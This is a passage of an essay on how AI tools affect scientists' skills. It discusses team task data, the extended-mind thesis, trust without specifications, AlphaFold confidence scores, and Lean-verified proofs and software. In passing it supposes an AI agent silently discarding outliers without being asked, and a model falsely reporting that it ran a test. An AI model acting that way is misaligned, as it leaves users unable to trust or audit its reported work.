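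Some evidence suggests that scientific teams have begun to divide their work differently. In *LLMs and the Organization of Scientific Work*, Bianchini and Coroama (2026) examined statements of who did what in 117,211 papers published in PLOS ONE between 2018 and 2025. They grouped the work into six kinds of task and compared each year with 2022, adjusting for field, team size and other characteristics. By 2025, the share of a team credited with developing the ideas had fallen by 2.6 percentage points, and the share credited with writing had fallen by 2.7. For teams of ten, that is about one fewer person credited with ideas in every four papers. Each author also did slightly fewer kinds of task, and teammates' tasks overlapped less.

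Bianchini and Coroama interpret this as greater individual autonomy, because a researcher with a language model needs less help from colleagues. If they are right, these scientists have gained some of the independence that machinists lost. But when fewer people on a team work on the same task, fewer may be able to notice a mistake in it.

The changes are small and occurred mainly in newly formed teams. They also reversed an earlier rise, so authors in 2024 and 2025 did about 3.2 kinds of task on average, almost exactly as many as in 2018 and 2019. Bianchini and Coroama could not see which researchers used AI, and they had no unaffected group for comparison because ChatGPT became available to everyone at once, so something else may have caused the shift.

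### Where the factory analogy fails

In Taylor's machine shop, managers planned the work and machinists carried it out. A scientist who uses an AI agent often plans the work and leaves the execution to the tool, and so is more like Taylor's managers than his machinists. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* (2026) describes scholars who state what they want to study and let agents do the rest. Khosravirad, in *Researcher in the Age of AI from Computational Laborer to Conceptual Orchestrator*, welcomes this and expects researchers to be valued more for formulating problems creatively.

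The division may not stay so favorable to scientists. *Vibe Researching as Wolf Coming* also asks whether they are becoming curators who select from AI-generated options. It argues that every stage of research, including choosing a question, contains some work that people can delegate and some that they can't. A scientist can therefore give up some of the planning without noticing, even though no manager has taken it away.

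New skills may also replace the old ones. *Orchestrating LLM Agents for Scientific Research* (2026), a pilot study in which AI agents generated and evaluated multiple-choice questions, concludes that the researchers' role was reskilled, as they spent less time writing questions and more time specifying what the agents should produce and analyzing the agents' failures. The study compares this with the rise of bioinformatics in the 1990s, which combined biology with computing. Its conclusion rests on the experience of its own team, who already knew their subject. *AI in Science* distinguishes "ordinary" scientists from AI experts and argues that the gains from better AI depend on the number of AI experts. This suggests that control could also shift within science, toward researchers who know how to direct the tools.

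The people most like machinists may be the graduate students and assistants who used to carry out the work. But as Data & Society points out, graduate students "have never only been workers". Training is one of the purposes of a university, whereas a factory owner has little reason to keep paying for training that machines have made unnecessary. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* recommends that students keep running experiments even where a model has already predicted the result accurately. Jeannot fears that institutions will instead be tempted to hire fewer doctoral students if an AI system can do in hours what takes a student three years.

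An AI company sells scientists a service. It doesn't employ them, assign their work or set their pace. If scientists come under pressure to produce more with AI, the pressure will probably come from universities and funders. Friedman's responsible autonomy describes their relationship with scientists better than Taylor's instructions do, because a university rarely tells professors how to analyze their data but does judge them on what they publish.

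The analogy is weakest on who ends up with the knowledge. Taylor's tests produced explicit rules that a manager could read and apply. Training a model on scientific papers gives its developer a tool that can do some of the work, but no such rules for how to do it. *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery* argues that papers also leave out much of what scientists know, because people learn it by doing research. A company can therefore control access to a model without having the skill that its customers are losing. If a biologist no longer knows why one statistical test suits a particular experiment better than another, the company that sells the model may not employ anyone who knows either.

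## The view that a trusted tool becomes part of its user's mind

Some philosophers of mind hold that a tool someone relies on closely enough is literally part of that person's mind, a view called the extended-mind thesis. They reject Bainbridge and Braverman's assumption that a skill belongs to a person, who can lose it when a machine takes over the work. If they are right, an engineer who gave up logarithms for a calculator lost nothing, because the engineer and the calculator together can still multiply. Other defenders of the calculator objection accept that the engineer lost a skill and try to show that the loss did no harm.

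### Otto's notebook

The philosophers Andy Clark and David Chalmers proposed the thesis in *The Extended Mind* (1998). They start with the computer game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Rotating a shape in your head takes about a second. Rotating it on the screen takes about 0.3 seconds, including the time to choose the button, and players often do this just to find out whether the shape will fit. Clark and Chalmers then imagine a brain implant that rotates shapes as fast as the button does. They expect us to count the implant's work as thinking, and they see no relevant difference between it and the button except that the implant is inside the skull. They conclude that if we would call a process cognitive when it happened in the head, we should also call it cognitive when it happens elsewhere. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

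Their other example is about belief. Inga hears of an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and walks there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease, writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he always carries. He looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street too. Inga believed that the museum was there even before she recalled it. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he looked it up, since he uses the notebook as she uses her memory. They also imagine a twin of Otto who once wrote down 51st Street by mistake. In their view the twin has a different belief from Otto, although their bodies and brains are identical.

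Four features make the notebook a clear case:

- Otto uses it constantly, and rarely acts without consulting it when it would be relevant.
- The information is readily available to him.
- He automatically endorses what he finds there.
- He consciously endorsed the information at some point in the past, and it is there because he did.

Clark and Chalmers are unsure whether past endorsement is necessary, because people may acquire some beliefs without ever consciously accepting them. They think the other features are crucial.

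Knowing an address is not a skill, so the thesis must be extended to skills before it supports the calculator objection. Fulda (1998) did this in *"The Extended Mind"--Extended*, which applies the argument to knowing how to do things. The philosopher Brie Gertler separates Clark and Chalmers's claim about beliefs, which she considers more contentious, from their claim about mental processing. Mental processing could include the use of a calculator that someone always carries and consistently relies on. The claim about processing is more relevant to skills, and its conditions are easier to meet. Clark and Chalmers mainly require the tool to be available whenever the person needs it, and they mention the old image of an engineer with a slide rule hanging from his belt.

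### A pocket calculator as part of the mind

Anyone with a phone has a calculator readily available, but not everyone uses it constantly. An engineer might reach for it at every multiplication, while a shopper might usually estimate the bill.

The condition of automatic endorsement gives an odd result in Bernoff's story about chemistry exams, where some students copied down absurd answers that a rough estimate would have exposed. These students endorsed the calculator's display more automatically than careful students did, so by this condition the calculator was more fully part of their minds.

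Past endorsement is harder to satisfy because a calculator gives its user answers they have never seen, whereas Otto's notebook stores what he put in it. A defender could say that the user endorsed the method after learning what multiplication is and why the machine can be trusted to do it. That is reasonable for an adult who can do arithmetic, but much less so for a child who can only press the keys. It also helps that a calculator's method stays the same, so someone who accepts it once knows what they will be relying on in ten years.

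A tool's answers can be wrong even if the tool is part of its user's mind. If an early HP-35 was part of its owner's mind, then the owner got certain exponentials wrong, just as Otto's twin was wrong about where the museum was.

### An AI research assistant as part of the mind

Suppose a biologist uses an AI assistant for all her statistics, letting it choose the tests, write the code and explain the results. In 1998 Clark and Chalmers thought the internet would probably not qualify as part of someone's mind unless that person was unusually reliant on computers, skilled with them and trusting of them. The biologist may well be such a person, so she can meet the condition of constant use.

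Her access is less secure than Otto's because the developer can withdraw the model or her university can stop paying for it. Short interruptions are not a serious problem for the view, since, as Clark and Chalmers point out, Inga also loses access to her memories when she is asleep or drunk. A permanent withdrawal is more like brain damage. Clark and Chalmers accept this implication and suggest that interfering with someone's environment may sometimes be as morally serious as interfering with the person. *The Epistemic Politics of AI Anthropomorphism* (2026) applies the idea to AI companies. It argues that users experience restrictions on a system they reason with as restrictions on their own thinking, and that a company should have a proportionate justification for disrupting that thinking, even if the system only supports it from outside. Unlike brain damage, which affects people one at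 a time, the withdrawal of a model would affect all its users on the same day, including the colleagues the biologist would otherwise ask for help.

The developer can also change the model without withdrawing it. Suppose that after an update the assistant recommends a different way of handling missing data. If some of the biologist's beliefs are stored in the assistant, she has changed her mind without considering any reasons. Clark and Chalmers ask whether Otto would believe information that someone else had slipped into his notebook, but they give no categorical answer. The philosopher Kim Sterelny thought that the risk of such sabotage, or of dropping the notebook in a puddle, counted against treating it as part of Otto's mind. As *Shifting boundaries, extended minds* notes, he later softened this objection. Frankel (2025), in *AI may blunt our thinking skills*, describes a 2019 experiment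 in which people were fooled in this way. Volunteers typed out a list of words to help them remember it, and the researchers secretly added a word. The volunteers were highly confident that it had been on the original list. Oliveira (2025), in *Rethinking Human-AI interactions through the maintainability*, proposes maintainability as a new criterion for trusting AI as part of the mind.

The same model can also give different answers to the same question. If the assistant recommends one test seven times out of ten and a different test the other three, it is unclear which recommendation counts as the biologist's belief. This is a serious problem for the claim that the assistant holds her beliefs, because a standing belief has to stay roughly the same from one moment to the next. It matters less for the claim that she and the assistant share a skill, because human experts vary too, and we still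 call them skilled if they are usually right.

Most of what an assistant produces is new to its user, so she cannot have endorsed it in the past. The exception is a file of her own checked results that the assistant searches for her, which is close to Otto's notebook. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) think generated material needs its own category. They coin the word "midtended" for work that falls between what a person intends from within and what an extended process contributes from outside.

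It may also matter who starts the process. In *ChatGPT, extended*, Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025) connected a language model to a searchable database of 58 of Clark's publications and asked whether the database had become part of the model, as the notebook is supposed to be part of Otto. They concluded that it had not. One of their doubts was that Otto decides to open his notebook, while a separate program searched the database and passed the results to the model. The same doubt applies when a tool is supposed to extend a person rather than a model. The biologist makes the decision when she asks for a particular test. But if an AI agent discards some outliers halfway through an analysis without being asked, she may never learn that it did.

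Their other doubt was that the model often didn't need the database. When they switched the database off and told the model to impersonate Clark, it answered some questions almost as well, presumably because it had encountered his work in training. Otto has no memory of the address to fall back on, so the comparison with him fits best when the person cannot do the task alone. A biologist who uses an assistant for statistics is more like Otto if she has forgotten how to do them herself.

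### Automatic endorsement and doubt

Otto does not fact-check his notebook, but a scientist should check what an AI assistant tells her, because it makes mistakes and often sounds just as confident when it is wrong. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* concludes that a language model used well is "consulted, not extended" and does not meet Clark and Chalmers's conditions.

This is a problem for anyone who uses the thesis to defend skill offloading, because the argument that no skill has been lost is strongest when the tool's failures are least likely to be detected. If the biologist checks the assistant's statistics, she is using her own statistical skill, so she has not given it up. The assistant is more plausibly part of her mind if she accepts every answer, but then nobody is looking for its errors.

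One response is to relax the condition, since people don't automatically endorse everything they remember either. Inga might recall the address and look it up anyway, and nobody would conclude that her memory was outside her mind. Some later supporters of the thesis also treat extension as a matter of degree. *Hallucinating with AI* (2025) explains that they think a tool can complement the brain without working like it, and can be more or less integrated with its user. On that view, doubting an assistant might make it less integrated with the user's mind without excluding it.

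In *AI Extenders*, Hernández-Orallo and Vold use the term "AI extenders" for AI systems that people use as cognitive tools. They mean systems that do not act autonomously, so the idea does not obviously cover research agents. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* prefers this account because it does not require automatic endorsement, and because it allows that users may lose the ability they have extended, become dependent on the tool, or be manipulated through it. A defender who adopts the account can still claim that AI extends the mind, but can't use it to show that the user loses nothing, because it treats the loss of the user's own ability as a real risk.

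### Clark on when to trust AI

Clark still holds his general view but has become more cautious about trusting tools. In a 2025 article on generative AI he called for "extended cognitive hygiene", which *Doom Researching* (2026) describes as the critical habits that keep a person's own thinking from degrading when they delegate some of it. We should be careful about which mental processes we let AI replace, just as we should be careful about which ideas we take in.

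Clark gave more practical advice in an interview with Frankel. He regards extending the mind as neither good nor bad in itself, but worries that people who extend theirs into online services will be vulnerable to power cuts and cyberattacks. He recommends trusting generative AI less, and treating it like a colleague who "sometimes has great ideas, but sometimes is entirely off the rails". He thinks people should work on a problem themselves before turning to AI. He says it can be safe to be lazier when gathering a lot of publicly available information, though he would still double-check the result.

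Clark responds to the tension by saying that people have to learn when to trust their tools. This is sensible, and people already do it with their own memories, relying on them for the way home but not for what someone said ten years ago. They learned this from years of finding out that they were wrong. A scientist can learn the same about an AI assistant only if she finds out about its mistakes, and a new version may make different ones. She also needs to know enough statistics to recognize when the assistant is badly wrong. Clark's advice thus depends on people keeping a skill of their own, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that nobody needs to worry about losing skills to a trusted tool.

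The evidence for thinking before using a tool is limited. Frankel describes a study at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which people who had first written an essay unaided still showed high brain connectivity when they rewrote it with ChatGPT. Brain connectivity does not measure skill. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* also notes that the study was small and that other researchers have criticized its analysis.

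### Coupling and constitution

The philosophers Fred Adams and Ken Aizawa think the thesis rests on a mistake. A process can be coupled to something outside it, in the sense of depending heavily on it, without that thing being part of the process. They mock the idea that coupling is enough with a riddle in which a pencil thinks that two plus two equals four because it is coupled to a mathematician. They also argue that the marks in Otto's notebook have meaning only because people have agreed on it, whereas thoughts have meaning without any such agreement.

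Clark has replied that nobody claims the pencil thinks by itself. A single neuron doesn't think either, yet it is part of a brain that does. This answers the riddle but doesn't show which aids count as part of the mind, since a mathematician also depends on coffee and electric light. *Gradual Cognitive Externalization* (2026) proposes three tests for an AI system. The person and the system must adapt to each other, the system must perform the same function as the mental process, and the two must be causally coupled. According to the paper, critics must either name something measurable that such a system would still lack or deny that a mental process is defined by what it does. Adams and Aizawa could easily accept the second option, because they already believe that thoughts have a kind of meaning that notebook entries don't.

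Many people who side with the critics accept what *From Wide Cognition to Mechanisms* calls embedded cognition, the view that thinking relies on tools that are not literally parts of the mind. Which side is right makes little difference to the question of lost skills. Clark and Chalmers say that taking away the external part makes a person less competent, as removing part of the brain would. Their critics expect the same drop in performance but describe it differently.

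### Whose success a right answer is

Virtue epistemologists, who explain knowledge in terms of the knower's abilities, raise a different problem. Duncan Pritchard imagines a man called Temp who reads the temperature of a room from a broken thermometer, while a hidden helper adjusts the heating so that the room always matches the reading. Temp's beliefs are always true, but not because of any ability of his, so Pritchard denies that he knows the temperature.

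The biologist is better off than Temp, because an AI assistant that gives good answers is not broken. But if she can't tell a sound analysis from a bad one and doesn't know how often the assistant errs, very little of her success is due to her. Pritchard does allow for extended knowledge. On his account, a tool's success can count as its user's own once the user has integrated the tool with their other abilities, which involves appreciating that it is reliable and being ready to notice when it isn't. An experienced statistician who has tested the assistant on problems she can solve might meet this condition, but a student who simply accepts its answers would not.

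This version of the thesis is more useful than Otto's case for judging skill offloading, because it connects ownership of a result to the user's ability to recognize failure. Rivera-Novoa and Duarte Arias (2025) argue in *Generative Artificial Intelligence and Extended Cognition in Science Learning Contexts* that generative AI is likely to substitute for the thinking science students would otherwise do, which could leave them passive and weaken their development of cognitive skills.

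### A proposal to regulate person and AI together

If a person and an AI system form one mind, it may make sense to design safeguards for both at once. *AI as Part of Self* (Gutoreva, Tsim and Papakonstantinou, 2026) proposes this and calls it "cognitive co-regulation". People would still set goals, judge values and interpret results in context, while AI would find patterns and combine information, and each would constrain the other. AI systems would have to justify their answers, show uncertainty, draw on varied sources, and prompt users to check when the stakes are high.

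Gutoreva and colleagues see the danger in "unstructured delegation", in which AI takes over evaluation and nobody develops new practices to replace it. A user may then feel that they understand a result because an explanation is always on the screen, even though they could no longer audit it. The researchers do not consider deskilling dangerous in itself, since people have always reorganized their abilities around new tools.

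Gutoreva and colleagues suggest measuring the connection by how far people's conclusions differ from the AI's suggestions under matched conditions. Agreement alone would be hard to interpret, because people may agree with the AI out of dependence or because it is right, so researchers would have to include cases in which it is wrong. Gutoreva and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has directly validated their framework, and that ideas developed for chatbots may not apply to agents working on long tasks.

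Their argument also has an internal problem. They reject ordinary human supervision partly because AI changes the mental strategies people would use to supervise it, but people would need those same strategies to do their share of the co-regulation. If relying on AI has weakened a biologist's judgment, it will still be weak when she acts as a partner instead of a supervisor.

### If the mind does extend

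If Clark and Chalmers are right that the assistant is part of the biologist's mind, experiments that take AI away would give a misleading picture of what people can do, like testing Inga's memory under anesthetic. The fair comparison would be between the person before AI and the person with it. This correction is useful for anyone who will always have the tool, but the comparison may still show no benefit. In the Polish colonoscopy study, doctors with AI did no better than they had before they started using it.

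Accepting the thesis would not make the loss harmless, because the biologist's results would be no more accurate and her errors no easier to find. It would mean only that she could lose her statistical skill when a company retires a model, rather than by neglecting it. Stronge (2026), in *The ethics of extension*, discusses who should own and control the external parts of people's minds, and argues that social and economic policy should reflect the extended view. The question of ownership and control hardly arises for a calculator, because its owner can keep it.

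The thesis also obscures the difference between a veteran who has stopped doing statistics and a student who never learned. Both can complete an analysis with the assistant, so both have the skill according to the thesis. The difference would show only if the assistant became unavailable.

Babbage's worry about people who all work from the same faulty table also applies to people who share a tool. If thousands of scientists extend their minds with one model, their minds all have a part in common. A second scientist who uses the same assistant to confirm the biologist's analysis is then a little like the biologist checking it again herself.

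## Tools built to a specification and AI models without one

Early HP-35 calculators got some exponentials wrong, but nobody doubted what the right answers were. Critics of the calculator objection doubt that the same is true of AI research tools.

### How a standard fixes the right answer

Computers store most fractions in floating-point form, a kind of scientific notation with a fixed number of digits. Most quotients have too many digits to fit, so the machine has to round them. Until the mid-1980s, manufacturers rounded in different ways, and the same program could give different results on different computers. The Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers dealt with this in 1985 by publishing a standard, IEEE 754, that fixes a single correct result for each basic operation. To find the correct result of a division:

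1. Work out the exact quotient, as if there were room for unlimited digits.
2. Round it to the nearest number that the format can hold. (If two are equally near, the default rule takes the one whose last digit is even.)

Suppose a format holds three decimal digits. The exact value of 2 ÷ 3 is 0.6666…, which lies between 0.666 and 0.667 and is nearer to 0.667, so 0.667 is the only correct result. The usual 64-bit format works the same way with 53 binary digits, or about 16 decimal ones. The standard also covers cases such as 1 ÷ 0, which gives infinity, and 0 ÷ 0, which gives a value meaning "not a number".

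The rule for division is a specification because it doesn't depend on any particular machine. Engineers can build the divider however they like, and someone who has never seen the circuit can check its answer by multiplying back. Any result that breaks the rule is a fault, even if the error is too small to bother anyone. The divider in Intel's 1994 Pentium chip had a fault of this kind.

Testing means running the divider on many inputs and comparing its results with the correct ones. Nobody can test every pair of inputs. Each input has 2⁶⁴ possible bit patterns, so there are about 3.4 × 10³⁸ pairs, and checking a billion a second would take about 10²² years. A rare fault can therefore go undetected despite extensive testing. Formal verification is a mathematical proof that the design gives the specified result for every input. In the 1990s J Moore, Thomas Lynch and Matt Kaufmann proved this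 for the division routine of AMD's K5 processor, using a program that checked each step of the proof.

Engineers can also combine the two methods. Amazon's cloud business did this for Cedar, its language for controlling who may do what in a computer system. It wrote a simple model in Lean and proved security properties of the model. According to Lean's website, the company then compared the production code with the model by giving both the same inputs.

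A machine can meet its specification and still surprise its user. On a computer that follows the IEEE 754 standard, 0.1 + 0.2 comes out as 0.30000000000000004, because neither 0.1 nor 0.2 has an exact binary form. A programmer who needs exact sums of money needs a different kind of arithmetic. So even when a calculator is faultless, someone has to decide whether its specification suits the job.

### What a trained model has instead

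Voinea and colleagues contrast a calculator, in which every operation has one verifiable outcome, with a language model, which generates text partly at random and rarely gives the same output twice. The randomness matters less than the fact that nobody has written down which of a language model's outputs are correct. A developer can turn the randomness off, and a program that uses random numbers can still meet a specification, for example by returning any prime number with 100 digits.

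Developers do have a training objective, and it is as precise as anything in IEEE 754. In the first stage of training, they adjust the model to give a high probability to each next word in a large body of text. If the model gives that word probability *q*, the penalty is −log *q*, which is about 0.7 when *q* is 0.5 and 4.6 when *q* is 0.01. But this penalty measures how well the model predicts text, including mistaken text. If most pages that mention a physical constant give the wrong value, the model does better on the objective by predicting the wrong value.

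Later stages of training reward answers that pass an automatic check or that human raters prefer. An automatic check of an equation's solution applies a real specification to that equation, but raters can reward only what looks right to them. Both kinds of reward cover the training problems, and the developer hopes that what the model learned will carry over to others.

Test scores have a similar limit. A benchmark's answer key gives the right answers only to its own questions. A calculator that got one sum in ten wrong would be faulty, but no one guaranteed that a model scoring 90% would get the other 10% right.

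The best candidates for a specification are the documents in which companies describe how their models should behave. OpenAI even calls its document the Model Spec. Anthropic published a new constitution for its Claude models in January 2026 and uses it in training. The companies wrote these documents independently of any particular output, and some outputs clearly violate them. The Model Spec ranks the instructions a model receives, so a model violates it by following a user's instruction when a developer's legitimate instruction should take priority. A model violates both documents if it falsely reports that it ran a test.

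Neither document, however, determines the correct answer to a research question. If a biologist asks a model whether a drug lowers blood pressure, the model might answer honestly, admit its uncertainty and follow every line of the constitution, yet compare the wrong patients. These documents specify conduct, like a code of ethics for doctors, and a doctor can follow the code and still misdiagnose a patient. Anthropic's constitution also mostly explains reasons and leaves the model to weigh them, so two careful readers may disagree about whether a particular answer complied.

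Scientists don't have a specification either, so a defender of AI tools could say that this standard is unfair. The lack of a specification is indeed a poor reason to reject a tool outright. But the defender is now comparing AI with a human colleague instead of a calculator, and people trust colleagues and calculators for largely different reasons.

### Trust based on a track record

Doctors prescribed aspirin for about seventy years before John Vane explained in 1971 how it works. They trusted it because it had helped their patients. A defender of the calculator objection can similarly argue that scientists should judge an AI tool by how often it has been right.

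Philosophers studied this problem in computer simulations before they applied it to AI. Paul Humphreys called a process epistemically opaque to a person who doesn't know all the steps that matter to its result. It is *essentially* opaque if the person could not know them all, given their nature. A calculator is opaque to most of its owners, but an engineer can learn its algorithm. A large neural network's developers can look up any of its billions of weights and repeat any single multiplication, but no human could follow them all as a line of reasoning.

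Opacity is a separate problem from the lack of a specification. An inspector could test a sealed division circuit against IEEE 754, the standard for floating-point arithmetic, without knowing what was inside it. Opacity does more harm when there is no specification, because people then can't check the result against a rule or examine how the tool reached it.

In *Grounds for Trust* (2018), Juan Durán and Nico Formanek argue that people can be justified in believing the results of an essentially opaque simulation. They call their view computational reliabilism, after the older theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. To show that a simulation is such a process, they look to four kinds of evidence:

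- verification and validation
- robustness analysis, which asks whether a result survives changes to the model
- the history of successful and failed uses
- expert knowledge

This is a good account of why people reasonably trust weather forecasts, but some of the evidence is harder to get for a trained model. Verification, in their sense, means checking that a program solves its equations correctly, and validation means comparing its results with the world. Meteorologists write down their equations before running a simulation, but a language model has no such equations for the biologist's question, so only validation is left. Agreement between several models is also less reassuring if the developers trained them on much the same text.

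The fourth item is awkward for anyone who wants to use the theory to defend skill offloading. If a tool is trustworthy partly because of expert knowledge, then the argument from track records depends on some experts still having the skill.

### AlphaFold's confidence scores

AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the three-dimensional shape of a protein from its sequence of amino acids. It has no specification from which someone could work out the right shape using the sequence alone. But experimenters can measure the shapes of many proteins, so its developers could compare its predictions with those measurements.

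AlphaFold 2 also estimates its own accuracy. It gives each amino acid a confidence score from 0 to 100, which predicts how well the distances to nearby atoms would match an experimental structure. DeepMind compared predicted and actual accuracy on 10,795 protein chains and found a correlation of 0.76. The public database marks scores above 90 as very high and those below 50 as very low. A very low score often means that that part of the protein has no fixed shape on its own.

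These scores help the "blind" user, who knows a tool's average error but not its error on the task at hand. A biologist can rely on the confident parts of a prediction and ignore the rest. But the same network produces the scores and the predictions, so the scores deserve trust only because people tested them too. Thomas Terwilliger and colleagues compared AlphaFold's predictions with experimental maps and found that even some of its very confident ones were distorted or had parts facing the wrong way. They recommend treating the predictions as exceptionally useful hypotheses.

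A track record covers only cases like those tested. AlphaFold's developers have not validated it for predicting the effects of mutations, and they warn that it may not show a protein unfolding when a mutation would make it unfold. A biologist can infer very little about such mutations from its success with thousands of natural proteins. A proof that a division circuit is correct, in contrast, also covers pairs of numbers that nobody has ever divided.

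It also takes many tests to establish that errors are very rare. Suppose a tool passes *n* independent tests without a mistake. If its true error rate were *p*, the chance of this would be (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 3/*n*. So 300 correct analyses in a row support an error rate below about 1%. It would take about three billion tests without an error to support a rate of one in a billion, like that of the almost perfect tool in the expected-loss model. A run of tests without an error is reasonable evidence for a tool that does one job over and over, but much weaker evidence for a general research assistant, because the most interesting questions are often unlike the ones people have already answered.

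### Checking a model's output against a specification

An AI model without a specification can still produce output that another program can check against one. The clearest example is a mathematical proof written in a formal language so that a proof assistant, a program such as Lean, can check every step.

*What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* (Hales, 2026) describes how quickly the work of formalizing proofs has changed. Thomas Hales proved the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres. Formalizing that proof took about 20 years of human work and about 500,000 lines. In September 2026 Anthropic announced a 13-million-line formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that AI had written in 11 days.

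As Kleppmann (2025) points out in *Prediction*, it doesn't matter if the AI model that writes such a proof hallucinates, because the checker will reject an invalid proof and the model can try again. A rejected proof wastes only computing time. In the expected-loss model, *p* then becomes the chance that the checker accepts a mistake, which is much smaller than the chance that the AI model makes one.

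Proof assistants had already helped settle doubts about Appel and Haken's computer proof of the four-color theorem. According to *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026), Georges Gonthier formalized the proof in 2005 in about 60,000 lines of Rocq, another proof assistant.

### The proof of the Riemann hypothesis

On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns the zeta function, whose zeros are closely connected with the distribution of the prime numbers. In ordinary notation, the version in Mathlib, Lean's shared library of mathematics, reads:

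If ζ(*s*) = 0 and *s* is not one of −2, −4, −6, …, then the real part of *s* is ½.

Loeffler and Stoll had reported on this formal statement more than a year earlier, in *Formalizing zeta and L-functions in Lean* (2025). So the specification existed before the proof and was not written to suit Claude.

The proof came as 17 million lines of Lean, with no paper that a person could read. Alpöge explained that written versions ran to more than 250,000 pages (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*). The next day, *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Lean and Mathlib communities, 2026) certified the proof as correct. The table shows what could have gone wrong and how people ruled it out.

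| Possible fault | How people ruled it out |
|---|---|
| Mathlib's statement is not the Riemann hypothesis | Experts in Lean and number theory had examined it |
| The code doesn't compile | Dozens of people compiled it and got the same exported proof |
| The code proves a different statement | Two independent programs compared its theorem with Mathlib's |
| Lean accepts an invalid step | Several other checkers, in different programming languages, also accepted the proof |

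The last row matters because Lean's kernel, the core program that decides whether a proof is valid, previously had a bug. A separately written checker is unlikely to have the same bug. Two of the checkers also come with a formal proof, relative to set theory, that they can't accept a false proof.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, ran his own checks and reported in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled and that the theorems depended only on Lean's three standard axioms. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again working with Claude, posted a version of about 76,000 lines that proved exactly the same statements. It also passed Rubinstein's checks, including those with six different kernels.

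Mathematicians can therefore rely on the theorem even though nobody could have checked the original proof by reading it. Understanding the argument is harder. Rubinstein has been writing a guide to it with the help of AI. The 265-page draft of November 22 reduced the hypothesis to thirteen simpler claims without fully proving any of them, and relied on the Lean code for the rest. Mathematicians can use the theorem without this guide, but they need it to adapt the method to another problem.

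### Whether the formal statement says what people meant

Only the first row of the table depends on human judgment about meaning. Lean can verify that a proof establishes a statement, but it can't verify that the statement is the one people intended.

Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a blog post by the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, gives a simple example. Someone might write Fermat's Last Theorem as the claim that aⁿ + bⁿ never equals cⁿ when *a*, *b*, *c* and *n* are natural numbers and *n* is at least 3. In Lean the natural numbers include 0, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³, so this claim is false. Lean still accepts it as a well-formed statement, but no one could prove it. A statement that is accidentally too easy is more dangerous, because it will have a valid proof. If a slip required *n* to be both at least 3 and less than 3, the theorem would be true only because no such number exists.

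A Lean expert can read two lines and find the error, but some statements depend on many more lines. The company Axiom used AI to formalize the classification of finite simple groups, one of the longest proofs in mathematics. The theorem's statement relies on about 5,600 lines of essential definitions, including those of the exceptional groups, and Buzzard had not met anyone who claimed to have checked all of the exceptional group definitions. He thinks the best evidence that the statement is right is that Axiom's code proves it. This is sensible because a random mistake in a definition would probably have made the theorem false, but the proof gives less protection against a mistake that makes the theorem easier to prove.

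People can also mistake a proof of one thing for a proof of another. In October 2026 OpenAI released hundreds of mathematics papers, with Lean code for 290 of their theorems. The Xena post reports that in about 38 cases the code did not even state the paper's main theorem. OpenAI had never claimed that it did, but a hurried reader might have assumed so. Tao (2026), in *Palomar*, announced a public registry of Lean results partly because non-experts find it difficult to check whether the code matches the theorem.

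A written proof needs checking separately from its Lean translation. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, asked a chatbot to translate a faulty argument into Lean. The theorem, that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when *x* is at least −1, is true because the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1). The written argument used (x − 1)(x + 1)² instead, which is negative at *x* = 0. The chatbot returned a valid Lean proof with the correct factors, so the check succeeded even though the written argument was wrong.

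Bastounis and colleagues found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof that solutions of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can break down in finite time. At one point the paper bounds a quantity using four extra derivatives, while the closest result in the Lean code needs five. They accept that the theorem is correct and do not say that the paper is wrong. The danger is that a scientist will use an intermediate result from the paper, believing that Lean has checked it.

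They also prove that translating mathematical prose faithfully is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve, so no program can do it in every case. This result covers every possible ambiguity in every possible text. People can still translate a clear statement correctly, as they did with the Riemann hypothesis.

### What a proof about software leaves out

The same method works for computer programs. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude, in a project with the company Theorem, had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. In the process, Claude found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years.

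The specifications came from fuzz tests, in which engineers feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs to see whether it crashes. A fuzz test tries only some of the possible inputs, whereas Claude had to prove that no input up to a certain size would cause a crash. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 entry points into the libraries and inputs of less than 64 megabytes. They assume a single-threaded program running on a mathematical model of a RISC-V processor and the Linux operating system, with a fixed amount of memory. Rocq checked every proof.

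These are strong guarantees about crashes, but most of them do little to show that the output is right. A library for reading images could return a blank picture every time and never crash. But according to OpenNET's *Аnthropic развивает технику для формальной верификации существующего ПО при помощи AI* (2026), a Russian news report, Claude also proved that the Linux kernel's version of the compression program zlib conforms to RFC 1950, the public document that defines its data format. That is much closer to what IEEE 754 does for division.

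People still have to read the specification, which can be long. Google DeepMind used AI agents to prove security properties of the code behind the messaging service Signal. Chaudhuri, Ferraiuolo and colleagues (2026), in *AlphaProof Code*, report about 6.5 million lines of proof that rest on about 26,000 lines of specifications and rules for how the processor behaves. Lean checks the proofs. If the specifications or rules contain a mistake, the proofs may be valid and the software insecure, so people's attention is most useful there. Reading those lines is a much smaller job than reading the proofs, but it takes someone who understands both Signal and the processor.

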